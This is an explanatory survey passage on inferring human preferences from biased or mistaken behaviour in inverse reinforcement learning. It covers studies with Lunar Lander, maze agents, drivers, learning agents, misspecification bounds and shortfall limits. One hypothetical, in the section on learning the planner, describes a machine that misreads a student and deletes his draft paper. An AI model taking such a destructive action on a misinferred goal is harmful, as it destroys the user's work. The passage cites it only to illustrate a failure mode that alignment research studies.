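In *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), Reddy, Dragan and Levine used this approach to model ignorance. They assume that a person acts almost optimally given her beliefs, but may be wrong about what her actions will do. They observe her performing tasks with known rewards, infer beliefs that would make her actions sensible, and use those beliefs to interpret what she does in other tasks. A single known task is not enough, because the belief that every action leads straight to the goal would explain anything she did. That explanation is much harder to sustain across several tasks with different goals.

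Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game about using thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, and the method inferred that they were playing as though the game were slower than it was. An assistant used these beliefs to work out where each player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there. Players crashed significantly less often with this help. Their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

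This suggests that the players wanted to land safely and misunderstood the controls. However, the craft also moved 30% more slowly with the assistant, which could have made landing easier whatever the players believed. In this study, Reddy and colleagues compared the assistant only with unassisted play. Their simulations are clearer evidence because the researchers knew the simulated players' true beliefs. In the simulations, their method let them recover accurate rewards from misguided behaviour, while a method that learned beliefs and rewards together did much worse.

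### Learning the planner itself

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the whole planner without assuming what kind of mistakes people make. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. He may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish later. A machine that attributed his behaviour to impatience might conclude that he enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that he can write it again.

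Their methods assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. The reversed explanation would still fit, so they need a second assumption. One method assumes that the observer knows the rewards in some tasks. The other assumes that the person is close to optimal, so it starts with a planner trained on optimal behaviour and adjusts it.

The researchers tested these methods on simulated agents moving through mazes. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, impatient or wrong about risks. Each type had a version that also made random errors. The table gives the reward a perfect planner would earn by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over six types of agent.

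| Method | Agents without random errors | Agents with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, no learning of biases | 96% | 48% |
| Neural network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Neural network that assumes softmax behaviour | 75% | 85% |
| Learns the planner from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
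| Learns planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% | 3% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. Their results support this for agents that made no random errors, where the exact planner did best. For agents that did make random errors, however, both methods that learned the planner from a sensible starting point did far better than the exact planner.

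The last row shows the theorem's practical effect. With no assumption that the agents were competent, the inferred rewards were almost useless, yet this method predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls of the maze, it predicted 72% of the optimal agent's actions, compared with 62% for the method given some of the rewards and 64% for the one that started near optimal.

### When mistakes reveal more than good choices

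Mistakes can also help an observer who understands them. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers who differed in how much they valued speed. A driver who planned far ahead merged into the same gap however much he valued speed, but a short-sighted driver who valued it enough pulled out to overtake, even though this took him off the road. Watching the short-sighted driver therefore removed about half of the observer's uncertainty about four possible rewards, while watching the far-sighted one removed less than 1%.

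This works only if the observer knows that the driver is short-sighted. When Chan and colleagues treated systematic biases as random noise, the inferred rewards could be worse than the observer's initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength was often better than assuming noise.

Ignorance can be informative in the same way if the person is learning. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) gives an example with two actions that each produce an apple or a banana. If both actions are equally likely to produce either fruit, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either action, so her choices do not show which fruit she likes. A beginner who doesn't know this and gets an apple will tend to repeat the action if she likes apples and switch if she wanted a banana.

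In a maze with 25 possible rewards, an observer who wrongly assumed that the agent's behaviour was fixed ended up giving the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%. The observer often did much better when he knew that the agent was learning, even if he was wrong about exactly how it learned.

### How accurate the assumptions have to be

These simulations suggest that a roughly correct model of people's mistakes may be good enough. Worst-case mathematical results are less encouraging. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors each standard model of behaviour can tolerate while still identifying the best policies. A model that assumes optimal behaviour tolerates no errors, while the softmax model tolerates many, provided that the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. A consistent bias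 breaks that condition because it makes the person usually choose badly in some situations.

In later work, they found that even a tiny error about how much a person discounts the future can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose a course gives a student 900 units of value this term but takes away 1,000 next term, and it comes with a free book worth 5. If she values next term at 0.91 of this one, the offer is worth 900 + 5 − 910 = −5, so she declines. An observer who assumes 0.90 calculates that the course alone is worth 900 − 900 = 0, and concludes that she declined because she dislikes the book.

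The example needs large rewards and costs that nearly cancel out. Skalse and Abate accept that a researcher might avoid some of these failures by excluding such reward functions, but the researcher would have to be sure the true one was not among them. Their result is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding because they ask whether any reward function could mislead the observer, while Chan and colleagues measured average performance over a limited set.

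Another approach is to avoid modelling the planner in detail. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only that the observer knows a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. Their method keeps every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit:

best possible total − total the person earns ≤ that person's limit

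Suppose Anna and Ben value the same things, and each spends the evening revising, sleeping or watching television. The rewards for the three activities add up to 1. Anna always revises, which earns at most 0.1 less than the best activity, while Ben always sleeps, which earns at most 0.3 less.

| Revising | Sleeping | Television | Anna's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
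| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Kept |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | Ruled out by Ben |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Ruled out by Anna |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | Kept |

Kim and colleagues prove that observing more people never enlarges the set of possible rewards. They also show that the method can recover rewards that fit an ideal person's behaviour even if nobody it observes is close to ideal, as long as the people it observes make sufficiently varied choices. In their experiments with a simple grid world and with language models, the method outperformed the alternatives they tested. However, it cannot rule out a reward function that makes every activity equally good (last row of the table), because nobody can make a mistake under it. They address this problem separately.

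The limits have to come from somewhere other than the behaviour, and they have to be right. Suppose the first row is the truth, but the observer thinks too well of Ben and sets Ben's limit at 0.1. The observer will then rule out the true rewards and conclude that sleeping is worth almost as much to Ben as revising, when Ben was making a mistake.
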